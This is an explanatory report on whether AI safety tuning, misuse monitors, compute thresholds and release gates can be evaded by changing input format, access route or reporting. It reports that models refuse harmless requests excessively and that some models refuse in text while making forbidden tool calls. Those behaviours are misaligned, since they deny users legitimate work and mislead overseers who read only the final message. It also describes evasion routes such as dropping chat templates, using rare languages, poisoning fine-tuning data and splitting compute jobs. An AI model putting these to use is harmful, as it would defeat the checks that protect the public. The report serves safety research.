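# Whether AI safety checks and compute accounting can be evaded by changing the format or the reporting channel

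## What these checks measure, and what counts as changing the interface

AI safety checks are the training methods, monitoring systems, tests and legal rules that developers and governments use to keep AI models from contributing to serious harm. Most of them concern language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Nobody can observe the harm in advance, so each check relies on a measurable proxy for the risk, such as the wording of a request, the pattern of activity on an account, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, or a score on a test.

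Every proxy has an interface, meaning the form in which people reach a model or report on it. This includes the input format, the tools attached to the model, the access route, the test setup, and the reporting channel. A user or developer can often change the interface without changing the risk. Whether the check still works after such a change depends on how closely its proxy tracks the risk.

### Models, weights and templates

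A language model takes in a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine this calculation, and training means adjusting them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines with any input they like. Everyone else uses a product such as a chat app, or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive answers.

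The main training run teaches a model to continue text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually for a much shorter time, on a narrower set of examples. To make a chat assistant, they fine-tune it on conversations in which fixed markers, called the chat template, wrap each message and identify the speaker. The chat app adds these markers, so a person typing into it never sees them. The model receives them as tokens in the same sequence as the person's words, which is why it can come to depend on them.

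### The four checks

Safety tuning is training after the main run that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, so that it doesn't give somebody dangerous help. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good responses and adjusts the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and the update makes the better-graded answers more likely. The tuned model refuses or answers based on the whole token sequence, including the template.

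Neither method directly encodes "harmful intent" in the weights. Liu and colleagues split a prompt into C, the intent behind it, and S, surface features that often accompany refusals in the training data but don't determine whether the request is harmful. S includes chat template markers and alarming words such as "exploit". A well-tuned model would base its refusals on C. But S is the simpler pattern, and models tend to learn simple patterns first, so refusals can end up depending partly on S. The researchers offer this as an intuition about optimisation, supported by a heuristic analysis rather than a proof. The template gap, the difference in a model's safety score with and without its chat template, directly measures its dependence on the template.

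A monitor is a system that checks for misuse by examining prompts, answers, account behaviour or internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. It may let a request through, block it, pass it to a human reviewer or suspend the account. As a proxy for misuse, it measures resemblance to misuse that its builders had in mind or had examples of. The risk is much the same as with safety tuning, though a monitor that covers whole accounts can also detect a harmful project spread over many harmless-looking requests. A monitor on the developer's servers covers only the traffic that passes through them.

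A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step on numbers in the notation computers use for decimals. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken compute to the distance a car has travelled. The threshold treats two developers alike if they use the same total compute, even if one uses many chips for a month and the other uses fewer chips for a year.

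Compute thresholds are meant to address the risk that a very capable model will enable or cause large-scale harm, but they measure that risk indirectly, using compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for danger. The reasons for using them anyway are mostly practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that more training compute has been associated with more capable models, that developers can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders could in principle verify it, and that it singles out the best-funded companies. They also report that the link to capability has weakened, because developers now get gains from letting a model compute for longer while it answers and from training on text generated by other models. They still judge compute the best proxy available before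 deployment and recommend it for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but they don't claim that a given number of FLOP corresponds to a fixed level of ability. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want the threshold to serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, since it does not track every risk.

A release gate is a test a developer must pass, or a legal duty it must meet, before releasing a model. When the gate is a test, evaluators give the model tasks inside a harness, the software that provides its instructions, tools and memory, limits its time and scores its work. They also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, but the decision to release, restrict or withhold applies only to the model.

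A legal gate does not always require official approval before deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, instead requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The largest of these developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight,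 or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Which events count as deployment is a separate legal question.

### The threshold values, and whether they still stand

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act but is not a "frontier model" under SB 53.

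The European threshold was still 10^25 when the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, gives that figure in the law as consolidated on that date. The Omnibus postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models on their original timetable (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*). The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law from Parliament and Council. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

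California's figure is the one the legislature enacted in September 2025, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives the same number. The page also explains the annual review of the law's definitions, for which the department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early design decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. In November 2026 the state proposed mandatory standards and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, but these are recommendations and not yet law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the baseline standards would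 bind "all AI companies", which on its face would include developers far below 10^26.

Federal action could still change this. The 10^26 figure first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It reappears in the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill that covers only developers training above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would preserve more protective state laws. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far been executive actions, not statutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends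 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. SB 53 counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The Californian legislature evidently saw this gap, since it acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

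### When a check resists a change of interface

A check resists a change of interface if its verdict stays correct for every interface that preserves the risk. For example, if the risk is a dangerous request put to a model that can fulfil it, the check fails this condition if it gives a wrong verdict for even one interface through which the model can still fulfil the request.

The words "preserves the risk" exclude some apparent failures. If an odd format confuses a model so badly that it answers with nonsense, its failure to refuse does no harm. If a developer stays under the 10^26 threshold by training a smaller, less capable model, the risk has changed too, and the threshold has arguably done some good. A format may also preserve only part of the risk, making the answers somewhat worse but still useful, so a tester has to grade the answers as well as count refusals.

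"Correct" has to cover harmless cases too, because a model that refuses everything gives the same verdict in every format but is useless as a product. The keyword shortcut that Liu and colleagues describe makes a model wrongly refuse harmless requests, such as a network security student's question that contains the word "exploit".

People can change the interface in three ways. The first is to change the form of the input by writing a request in another language, putting it in another file type, or leaving out the usual template. The same request then reaches the same model as a different token sequence. Safety tuning is the check most vulnerable to this, but monitors that read text are also vulnerable.

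People can change how they access a model. The same model may be available in a chat app, through an API, inside another company's product and as downloadable weights, and these routes have different checks. A person running downloaded weights chooses the template, and the developer's monitor receives none of the traffic. Routes also differ in the tools they provide. A model that can search the web or run code can do more than the same model in a plain chat window, so a check run in the chat window may test a weaker system than the one in use.

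They can also change how development is organised or reported, though this option is mostly open to developers. Developers can change how they group computing jobs, which company runs them, which version goes to the evaluators, and whether a model is sold or only used in-house. None of this has to change the final weights. One example is compute structuring, which means splitting or altering computing jobs to avoid triggering a reporting threshold. SB 53 partly prevents this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the original run's compute, though much depends on the details of the counting rules. Release gates are vulnerable both to these changes and to changes in the harness.

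Changing the interface doesn't require bad intent. A programmer who builds an app on open weights and forgets the chat template has accidentally changed the input format, and the app's users get whatever safety behaviour is left. Intent does matter for estimating how often the weak interface will come up.

### Average failure and worst-case failure

In an invented example, a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in format A, 97% in format B and 60% in format C. Of ordinary traffic, 90% arrives in format A, 9% in B and 1% in C. Three summaries of the same model follow.

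| Summary (invented numbers) | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests answered, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the three formats | 85.3% | 147 |
| Average weighted by ordinary traffic | 98.4% | 16 |
| Worst format | 60% | 400 |

The plain average doesn't describe any actual group of users, because it depends on how many formats the tester included. Without format C, it rises to 98%. The weighted average gives the failure rate for people who send harmful requests in whatever format their app uses, without thinking about formats. If harmful requests are spread across formats in the same way as ordinary ones, 16 in 1,000 get an answer.

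That assumption fails once users choose. Somebody who wants the harmful answer and knows about format C will use it, and for that person the refusal rate is 60%, however rare the format is in ordinary traffic. It doesn't take many such people to spoil the weighted figure. If one in ten of those sending harmful requests switches to C, the number answered rises from 16 to 54 per 1,000, and if half of them switch it reaches 208. Retries widen the gap further. With three independent attempts, a user gets at least one answer about 78% of the time in format C and about 3% of the time in format A. (Real attempts are not fully independent, so these are rough figures.)

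When users choose the format, the worst-case result is the one that matters, especially where one success is enough to cause the harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance against that kind of harm. The worst case is also harder to establish, because testers may not have tried the worst format. The 60% in the example is the lowest result from only three formats. Testing a fourth could lower that minimum but not raise it, so the reported minimum is an upper limit on the true one.

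With compute thresholds, the developer chooses how to record its training compute. A regulator might find that 95 of 100 developers report their compute correctly under the rules. The regulator could infer little from that figure about the other five if they are the companies with a model just over the threshold and wide discretion in how they record the work.

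## Safety tuning that depends on the input format

Users can easily change the form of a request, so safety tuning protects only against requests that the model still refuses after such changes. Whether it still refuses depends on which features of the training examples it learned to associate with refusing. Two models with the same safety score in the chat format can therefore behave very differently outside it.

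### How refusals come to depend on the template

Safety-training examples are repetitive. Nearly every harmful request uses the same chat template, many contain the same alarming words, and the approved answers are close variants of one refusal. A model can therefore fit almost all of the examples with a crude rule based on the template and a few keywords. Once it does, little error is left to drive learning, and the model stops getting better at the harder task of judging intent. Maths training differs because the correct answers vary from problem to problem and no surface cue predicts them all, so errors persist and keep pushing the weights towards something that works.

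Liu and colleagues liken this to gradient starvation, where the gradient is the signal used in training to adjust each weight. They illustrate it with a toy model that predicts the response as θ_C·C + θ_S·S, where C is the intent behind the request, S is the surface cues, and θ_C and θ_S are weights learned in training. Because intent takes many forms, the gradient for θ_C varies from one example to the next. The template hardly varies, so the gradient for θ_S keeps pointing in the same direction and training settles θ_S first. If S alone fits the target, there is hardly any error left to train θ_C.

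Their record of a reinforcement-learning run fits this account. During the first 40 steps (a step is one update of the weights), the reward climbs quickly, the template gap widens, and the model refuses more and more harmless requests. Between steps 40 and 100, the template gap narrows while refusals of harmless requests keep rising, which suggests that the model has switched its main cue from the template to alarming words. After about 100 steps, the reward stays near its maximum of 1.0 and learning nearly stops.

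The arithmetic of the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), explains the third phase. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and gives each an advantage, (R − mean) / (standard deviation + ε), where R is the answer's reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When every answer in the group earns the full reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards no longer change the weights. A developer who watches only the reward can't tell whether the model earned it by judging intent or by reacting to keywords.

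The phases are an interpretation of curves, but a paired test gives more direct evidence that the model relies on keywords. The researchers wrote a harmless counterpart to each of 150 harmful requests, keeping the sensitive vocabulary. A model trained with standard GRPO barely distinguished between the two sets, withholding help on 98.67% of the harmful requests and refusing 94.67% of the harmless ones.

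### The template gap in numbers

Liu and colleagues average the template gap over several benchmarks:

gap = (1/B) × Σ (D_with − D_without)

B is the number of benchmarks, and D is the percentage of harmful requests for which the model avoids giving harmful help. The benchmarks use 250 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, 313 policy-violating requests from StrongReject, reworded by two automated methods, and 370 harmful requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The main test models are the 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1 (7 and 14 billion weights), which write out their reasoning before answering. "Remedy" in the table means DeShortcut-Align, the training method the researchers propose.

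| Model and training | WildJailbreak, with / without template | StrongReject, with / without | WildChat, with / without | Template gap | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before safety tuning | 45.2 / 49.2 | 35.1 / 34.5 | 58.9 / 51.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 7B, supervised | 84.8 / 77.6 | 99.0 / 77.7 | 86.8 / 76.8 | 12.8 | 48.7 |
| 7B, supervised + remedy | 76.0 / 76.8 | 99.4 / 96.5 | 83.0 / 74.3 | 3.6 | 33.7 |
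| 7B, GRPO | 100 / 97.2 | 100 / 93.2 | 99.7 / 89.7 | 6.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B, GRPO + remedy | 97.2 / 95.2 | 98.6 / 94.0 | 95.4 / 91.1 | 3.6 | 31.0 |
| 14B, supervised | 92.0 / 85.2 | 99.8 / 96.9 | 94.3 / 81.4 | 7.6 | 45.0 |
| 14B, supervised + remedy | 80.0 / 77.2 | 99.7 / 97.9 | 86.2 / 78.9 | 4.0 | 22.7 |
| 14B, GRPO | 100 / 95.2 | 99.7 / 85.2 | 98.9 / 83.2 | 11.7 | 42.3 |
| 14B, GRPO + remedy | 93.6 / 92.4 | 99.0 / 96.7 | 92.4 / 84.9 | 3.7 | 20.3 |

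Before safety tuning, the 7B model scored almost the same with and without the chat template because it refused little in either format. Supervised safety tuning raised its scores everywhere, but more with the template. On StrongReject, testing only in the chat format would have shown a failure rate of 1%, while the rate without the template was 22%. Averaging over benchmarks hides some of this gap, since removing the template lowered the same model's WildJailbreak score by only 7 points.

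A classifier called Llama Guard graded these answers. On 150 sampled answers, it agreed with human experts 98.67% of the time for a model trained with the remedy, but only 77.33% of the time for the untuned model, whose answers it marked unsafe too often. Scores near 100 are therefore more trustworthy than scores in the middle.

Models that companies have released for general use can also give harmful answers more often when the chat template changes. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 700 harmful prompts, using each model's own template and a minimal one. With the minimal template, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.7% to 18.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 9.3% to 29.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 2.4% to 6.7% for Gemma-2-9B-it. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*,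 Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found a similar jump in the newer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 12.2% to 35.4% on the HarmBench benchmark.

### A remedy that hides the template during training

DeShortcut-Align works in three stages. The first looks for the words on which refusals depend. Liu and colleagues take a harmful request and a refusal that the model gives under three template settings. They replace one token of the request with a neutral placeholder and measure how far the probability of that refusal moves:

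sensitivity of token i = | average over the refusal's tokens of [log p(token, with i masked) − log p(token, full request)] |

They average the result over the three settings. A high value means that the refusal depends heavily on that token. This dependence isn't necessarily a mistake, because the token may be the word that carries the harmful intent.

The second stage makes those words unreliable as a cue for refusal. The researchers keep the most sensitive tokens, at most 15 and never more than half of the request, and have GPT-4o write a harmless request that contains them. DeepSeek-R1 then writes a helpful answer. For supervised tuning, the researchers add 627 of these harmless examples to 1,000 harmful ones. A model that refuses based on keywords alone gets the harmless examples wrong, so training continues to push it to use the rest of the sentence.

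The third stage deals with the template. A language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and the researchers block attention to the template's tokens. Each harmful training example passes through the model twice, once whole (X) and once with the template hidden (X_cf). The total loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

L = L_CE(y | X) + α · L_CE(y | X_cf)

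L_CE falls as the model gives more probability to the desired response y, so training rewards the same decision in both conditions. The weight α is 0.5. Reinforcement learning has no prewritten response, so the method uses the model's own answer to the full prompt if a judge scored it above 0.8, and penalises the model if that answer becomes improbable when the template is hidden.

Both headline gains are for the 7B model, but they come from different kinds of training. Supervised tuning reduced the template gap by 72%, and GRPO reduced refusals of harmless requests by 58%. On the 14B model, supervised tuning reduced the gap by 47% and GRPO reduced it by 68%, and both roughly halved refusals of harmless requests.

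A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a safer model, because the gap also shrinks when the score with the template falls. The average of the three scores without the template better shows how safe a model is when a user drops the template. The remedy raised this average for the 7B supervised model (from 77.4 to 82.5) and the 14B GRPO model (from 87.9 to 91.3). The 7B GRPO model's average stayed at 93.4, so its gap shrank almost entirely because its score in the chat format fell. The 14B supervised model's average fell from 87.8 to 84.7. Its gap nearly halved even though it became less safe in both formats, but it also refused far fewer harmless requests.

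The reason seems to be that the second and third stages work against each other. When Liu and colleagues used the hidden-template loss without the harmless examples, the 7B averages without the template rose to 86.2 (supervised) and 96.6 (GRPO), better than with the full method, but the models refused 48% and 70% of harmless requests. With the harmless examples alone, the template gap under GRPO grew from 6.5 to 12.9. Without the keyword shortcut, the model apparently went back to relying on the template. The same shift appeared early in the full training run, before they switched on the hidden-template loss.

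Other safety-tuning methods for reasoning models make different trade-offs. On the 7B model, STAR-1 had a gap of 15.4. RealSafe-R1 had a smaller gap of 9.0 but refused 69% of harmless requests. TARS refused only 12% of them, but its safety score was only 79% even with the template in place. Developers could also increase the weight of the hidden-template penalty. Under GRPO, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the gap to 1.7 and slightly raised the safety score, but accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 92.4% to 88.6%.

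These are all open reasoning models with 14 billion weights or fewer. The only repeated runs used a 1.7B model, where the remedy halved the gap from 23.8 to 11.9. That is still nearly as large as the 7B model's gap after ordinary supervised tuning. Liu and colleagues also note that models may use shortcuts other than templates and keywords, such as the position of a phrase or the style of a response.

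### Repairing a model when the harmful template is unknown

DeShortcut-Align is for a developer that controls the safety tuning. Guo and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes a safe model on outside data in which somebody has planted harmful examples. The model learns the skill the company wanted, but also learns to answer dangerous requests. The company can try to restore the model's refusals, but it doesn't know which template the harmful examples used.

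The researchers created this situation using the three released models above and three skills, including writing SQL database queries. After training on the mixture, which included 1,500 harmful examples, the models gave harmful answers to about 60% of the test prompts. The researchers then applied four existing repair methods and one of their own, choosing the repair template without regard to the template used for the harmful examples.

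The repair method, ROPD, uses two fixed models as teachers. The original model, from before the tampering, teaches the response to harmful prompts, and the tampered model teaches the SQL task. The model under repair starts as a copy of the tampered one and learns to match the next-token probabilities of the teacher assigned to each type of training example. The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is computed over the teacher's most probable tokens, with all other tokens grouped together. Only a company that still has the original model can use this method.

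When the researchers repaired and tested the SQL models in their native chat templates, ROPD reduced harmful answers to 2.1–2.4% for Llama-2, 6.6–11.1% for Qwen2.5 and 5.1–5.6% for Gemma-2, whichever template had carried the harm. An older method that restores part of the original weights left Llama-2 at 8.4%, 30.9% or 84.0%, depending on that template. Some of the older methods' best safety scores came from models that could no longer do their task well. One repaired Gemma-2 gave harmful answers to 0.1% of the prompts, but its SQL accuracy had fallen from 71% to 2%.

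Those tests used the template of the repair, whereas an attacker would use the template of the harmful training. Guo and colleagues checked that case for Llama-2. They trained the model to give harmful answers under the native template, then applied ROPD under the minimal one. More repair data helped but did not make up for the mismatch. The model still gave harmful answers to 41.6% of prompts in the native template after repair with 512 examples, and to 26.0% after repair with 6,500. When the repair also used the native template, the rate with 6,500 examples was 1.8%.

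The researchers also gave the same prompts, in the minimal template, to Llama-2 models that had passed the test in the native one. Harmful answers rose to 19.7% for ROPD and to between 22% and 42% for the others. The untouched Llama-2 had already given harmful answers to 18.6% of the prompts in the minimal template, so ROPD had returned the model almost exactly to its original rate. The researchers treat the rise as a limit on what repair can achieve, but a repair that copies the original model's refusals also copies their dependence on the template.

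### Safety lost in distillation

Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In distillation, a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. Budathoki and colleagues distilled three students that already had safety tuning, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. They trained each student once with the chat template and once without it, on the same text, then tested every version in both formats on two sets of harmful requests. The figures are the percentages of requests that drew a harmful answer, so lower is safer.

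| Student | Version | SORRY-Bench, chat | SORRY-Bench, non-chat | HarmBench, chat | HarmBench, non-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | before distillation | 26.7 | 35.2 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| | distilled with chat template | 30.9 | 54.4 | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| | distilled without it | 27.4 | 50.6 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | before distillation | 16.0 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| | distilled with chat template | 51.4 | 71.5 | 19.6 | 27.6 |
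| | distilled without it | 19.2 | 41.0 | 14.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | before distillation | 36.3 | 44.9 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| | distilled with chat template | 41.0 | 54.1 | 30.8 | 38.6 |
| | distilled without it | 34.9 | 57.7 | 17.8 | 38.4 |

When models were tested in the chat format, leaving the template out of training preserved much more of their original safety. Gemma's failure rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 3 points instead of 35. Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling without the template and deploying with it, though they say this still needs to be verified beyond their own setting. When the template is also left out at test time, the advantage usually shrinks, and in two cases it reverses. Gemma on HarmBench and Qwen on SORRY-Bench were less safe after training without the template than after training with it. The suggestion therefore helps people who use the chat interface but offers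 much less protection against someone who runs the weights directly.

The researchers measured each model's refusal direction, which is its average activation over harmful prompts minus its average activation over harmless ones. The two kinds of prompt separate along this direction. After distillation without the template, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. After distillation with the template, the similarity was only 0.53 to 0.75, and in Gemma the separation between harmful and harmless prompts fell by half. Budathoki and colleagues suspect that thousands of compliant answers in the chat format overwrite the link between the template and refusal. This link would be the same dependence that Liu and colleagues describe.

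Gemma's failure rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the student's template, but their figures suggest that the combination matters more.

### Missing the harm, or seeing it and answering anyway

A new language, a picture or a set of tools changes the input more than a template does. When a model gives a harmful answer in one of these formats, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and failed to refuse. Both failures look the same in the output, but they need different fixes. In the first case the model has to learn to detect harm in that format, while in the second the developer may only need to strengthen the link between detection and refusal.

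The clearest test of whether safety tuning depends on input format is to change the language of the prompt. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large web archive. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages, 78.9% in the middle seven and 43.9% in the six least-represented, which include Swahili and Khmer. From the best-represented group to the least, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. In the least-represented languages, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts. An automated grader labelled the refusals and tended to overcount them, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. The labels also don't measure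 how useful the answers were when the models did not refuse.

To test whether the models' activations distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction v from the ten best-represented languages and scored each prompt in the rarer languages by projecting its activations onto v. They measured how well these scores separated the two groups by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which the models seldom refused. But the harmful prompts in rare languages scored lower overall, and fewer reached the range in which a model refuses. Adding more of v to the activations restored refusals for many prompts, but not all.

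So these models often encoded whether a prompt was harmful, but their responses didn't reflect it. The paper's title overstates the result, since the researchers say that some languages may need new learning where the separation is weak. Also, v may partly track alarming vocabulary. The paired test by Liu and colleagues showed that a model can separate harmful from harmless prompts by vocabulary without judging intent. Ruling this out would require harmless prompts with the same alarming words, in every language.

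Aziz and colleagues calibrated a small classifier on the model's activations, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. The classifier then strengthened or removed the harmfulness direction as the model answered. In the six rarest languages, the difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 points to 54.5. Two existing methods, given the same data, reached 33.6 and 6.8.

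Researchers still disagree about how widely languages share a refusal direction. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) argues that earlier evidence for a universal direction came from a set of 14 languages in which only Yoruba was truly low-resource, and it adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Safety failures in such languages also affect ordinary speakers who aren't trying to evade anything. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tests for these failures in Somali, using plain requests instead of optimised attacks.

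### Images, speech and code

With image inputs, models show much the same split between registering harm and acting on it. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that in three models that accept several kinds of input, the refusal directions computed from each kind are closely aligned. Yet *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that harmful text reliably triggers the computation behind refusals, while risky combinations of image and text often don't.

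Researchers made both models in that second study substantially more likely to refuse risky image-text inputs by adding a direction learned from harmful text to the models' internal activations. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) likewise reports safer behaviour on unsafe images in three vision-language models, using no image data to find the direction. One of the three, Gemma3 4B, became less safe again when the researchers applied the direction too strongly. These interventions require access to the model's internals, so developers can use them but companies that only buy access to the model cannot.

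Image-generating models can fail in a more basic way, when safety training teaches them to refuse a word but leaves the subject available. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes models trained to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. They refused most prompts containing the word "feet", but all except one never refused when a prompt used a rare expression for the same thing. A developer who had never heard that expression would have had no reason to test it.

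Evidence on speech is more limited. *OmniGuard* (2025) studies a separate classifier, not a model's own refusals, but it suggests a link between text and speech, because leaving text out of the classifier's training made it worse at judging spoken versions of written prompts.

Budathoki and colleagues only conjecture that code's own formatting conventions may interact with the chat template's markers. They leave open whether distillation on code weakens refusals in the same way as distillation on ordinary instructions.

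### Tool calls

A model with tools can do harm without writing a harmful sentence. It can look up a patient's records or send a payment by issuing a tool call, a structured command that software carries out, and a written refusal doesn't undo the action.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models refuse a request in text while making a forbidden tool call. It covered six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, using simulated tools in six regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. A run counted as a gap if the model made a forbidden call but its final message was a refusal that leaked no personal data, so a tester who read only that message would have passed it. All six models produced some gaps. Even when the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) told the models to check authorisation before calling a tool, 219 of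 roughly 4,500 misuse runs were gaps.

The total counts attempts under a strict rule. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool was a violation, so a model that opened a file and then stopped scored the same as one that was trying to export it. The results also depended on how the deployer worded the system prompt. Between the most cautious wording and the one that most encouraged tool use, the share of runs without a forbidden call differed by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls.

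Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a model that refuses a request in plain chat also avoids acting on it when given tools. They wrote 384 matched sets of harmful requests and tested five open models. The table gives the share of requests refused in chat, and the share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call. The last two columns show runs with a neutral system prompt and runs with explicit safety reminders separately.

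| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call despite chat refusal, all system prompts | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. Model size does not explain the models' ranking either. Command R looks safest mostly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Wording may also explain part of the difference between chat and tool use, since the tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not. Cartagena and Teixeira guarded against this by writing a second variant of each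 prompt that stated only the goal.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause in the refusal direction. In four of the five models, activations moved less far along this direction when tools were present. In all five, a low value along it predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. This resembles the pattern in rare languages. But restoring the value from the chat version removed between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and fewer than half in most models. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all instead of a safe one. Pushing the activations further along the direction nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed legitimate tool use or spoiled the output.

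A weakened refusal signal therefore explains part of the failure with tools, but much of it remains unexplained. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by training models on text refusals alone and then checking their tool calls. The link between refusing in text and making safe tool calls was partial and varied by model, so a developer who wants safe tool calls has to test those calls directly.

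## Monitors of prompts, answers and accounts

A refusal comes from the same model that has the dangerous knowledge, so a format that weakens the refusal can leave the knowledge accessible. Developers therefore run monitors alongside the model, which can block an answer the model would otherwise give. How well a monitor works after a change of format depends on what it checks. It can work on a different access route only if the traffic on that route reaches it.

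### Classifiers on prompts, answers and whole exchanges

Most monitors are classifiers, models that score how likely a text is to be harmful. The developer blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless work.

A prompt classifier checks the prompt before the model writes anything. Like safety tuning, it relies on training examples, so a prompt in an unfamiliar format can get past it. An answer classifier checks the text as the model produces it, so the prompt's template or language should matter less, as long as the harmful answer is in plain words. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one of each. On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

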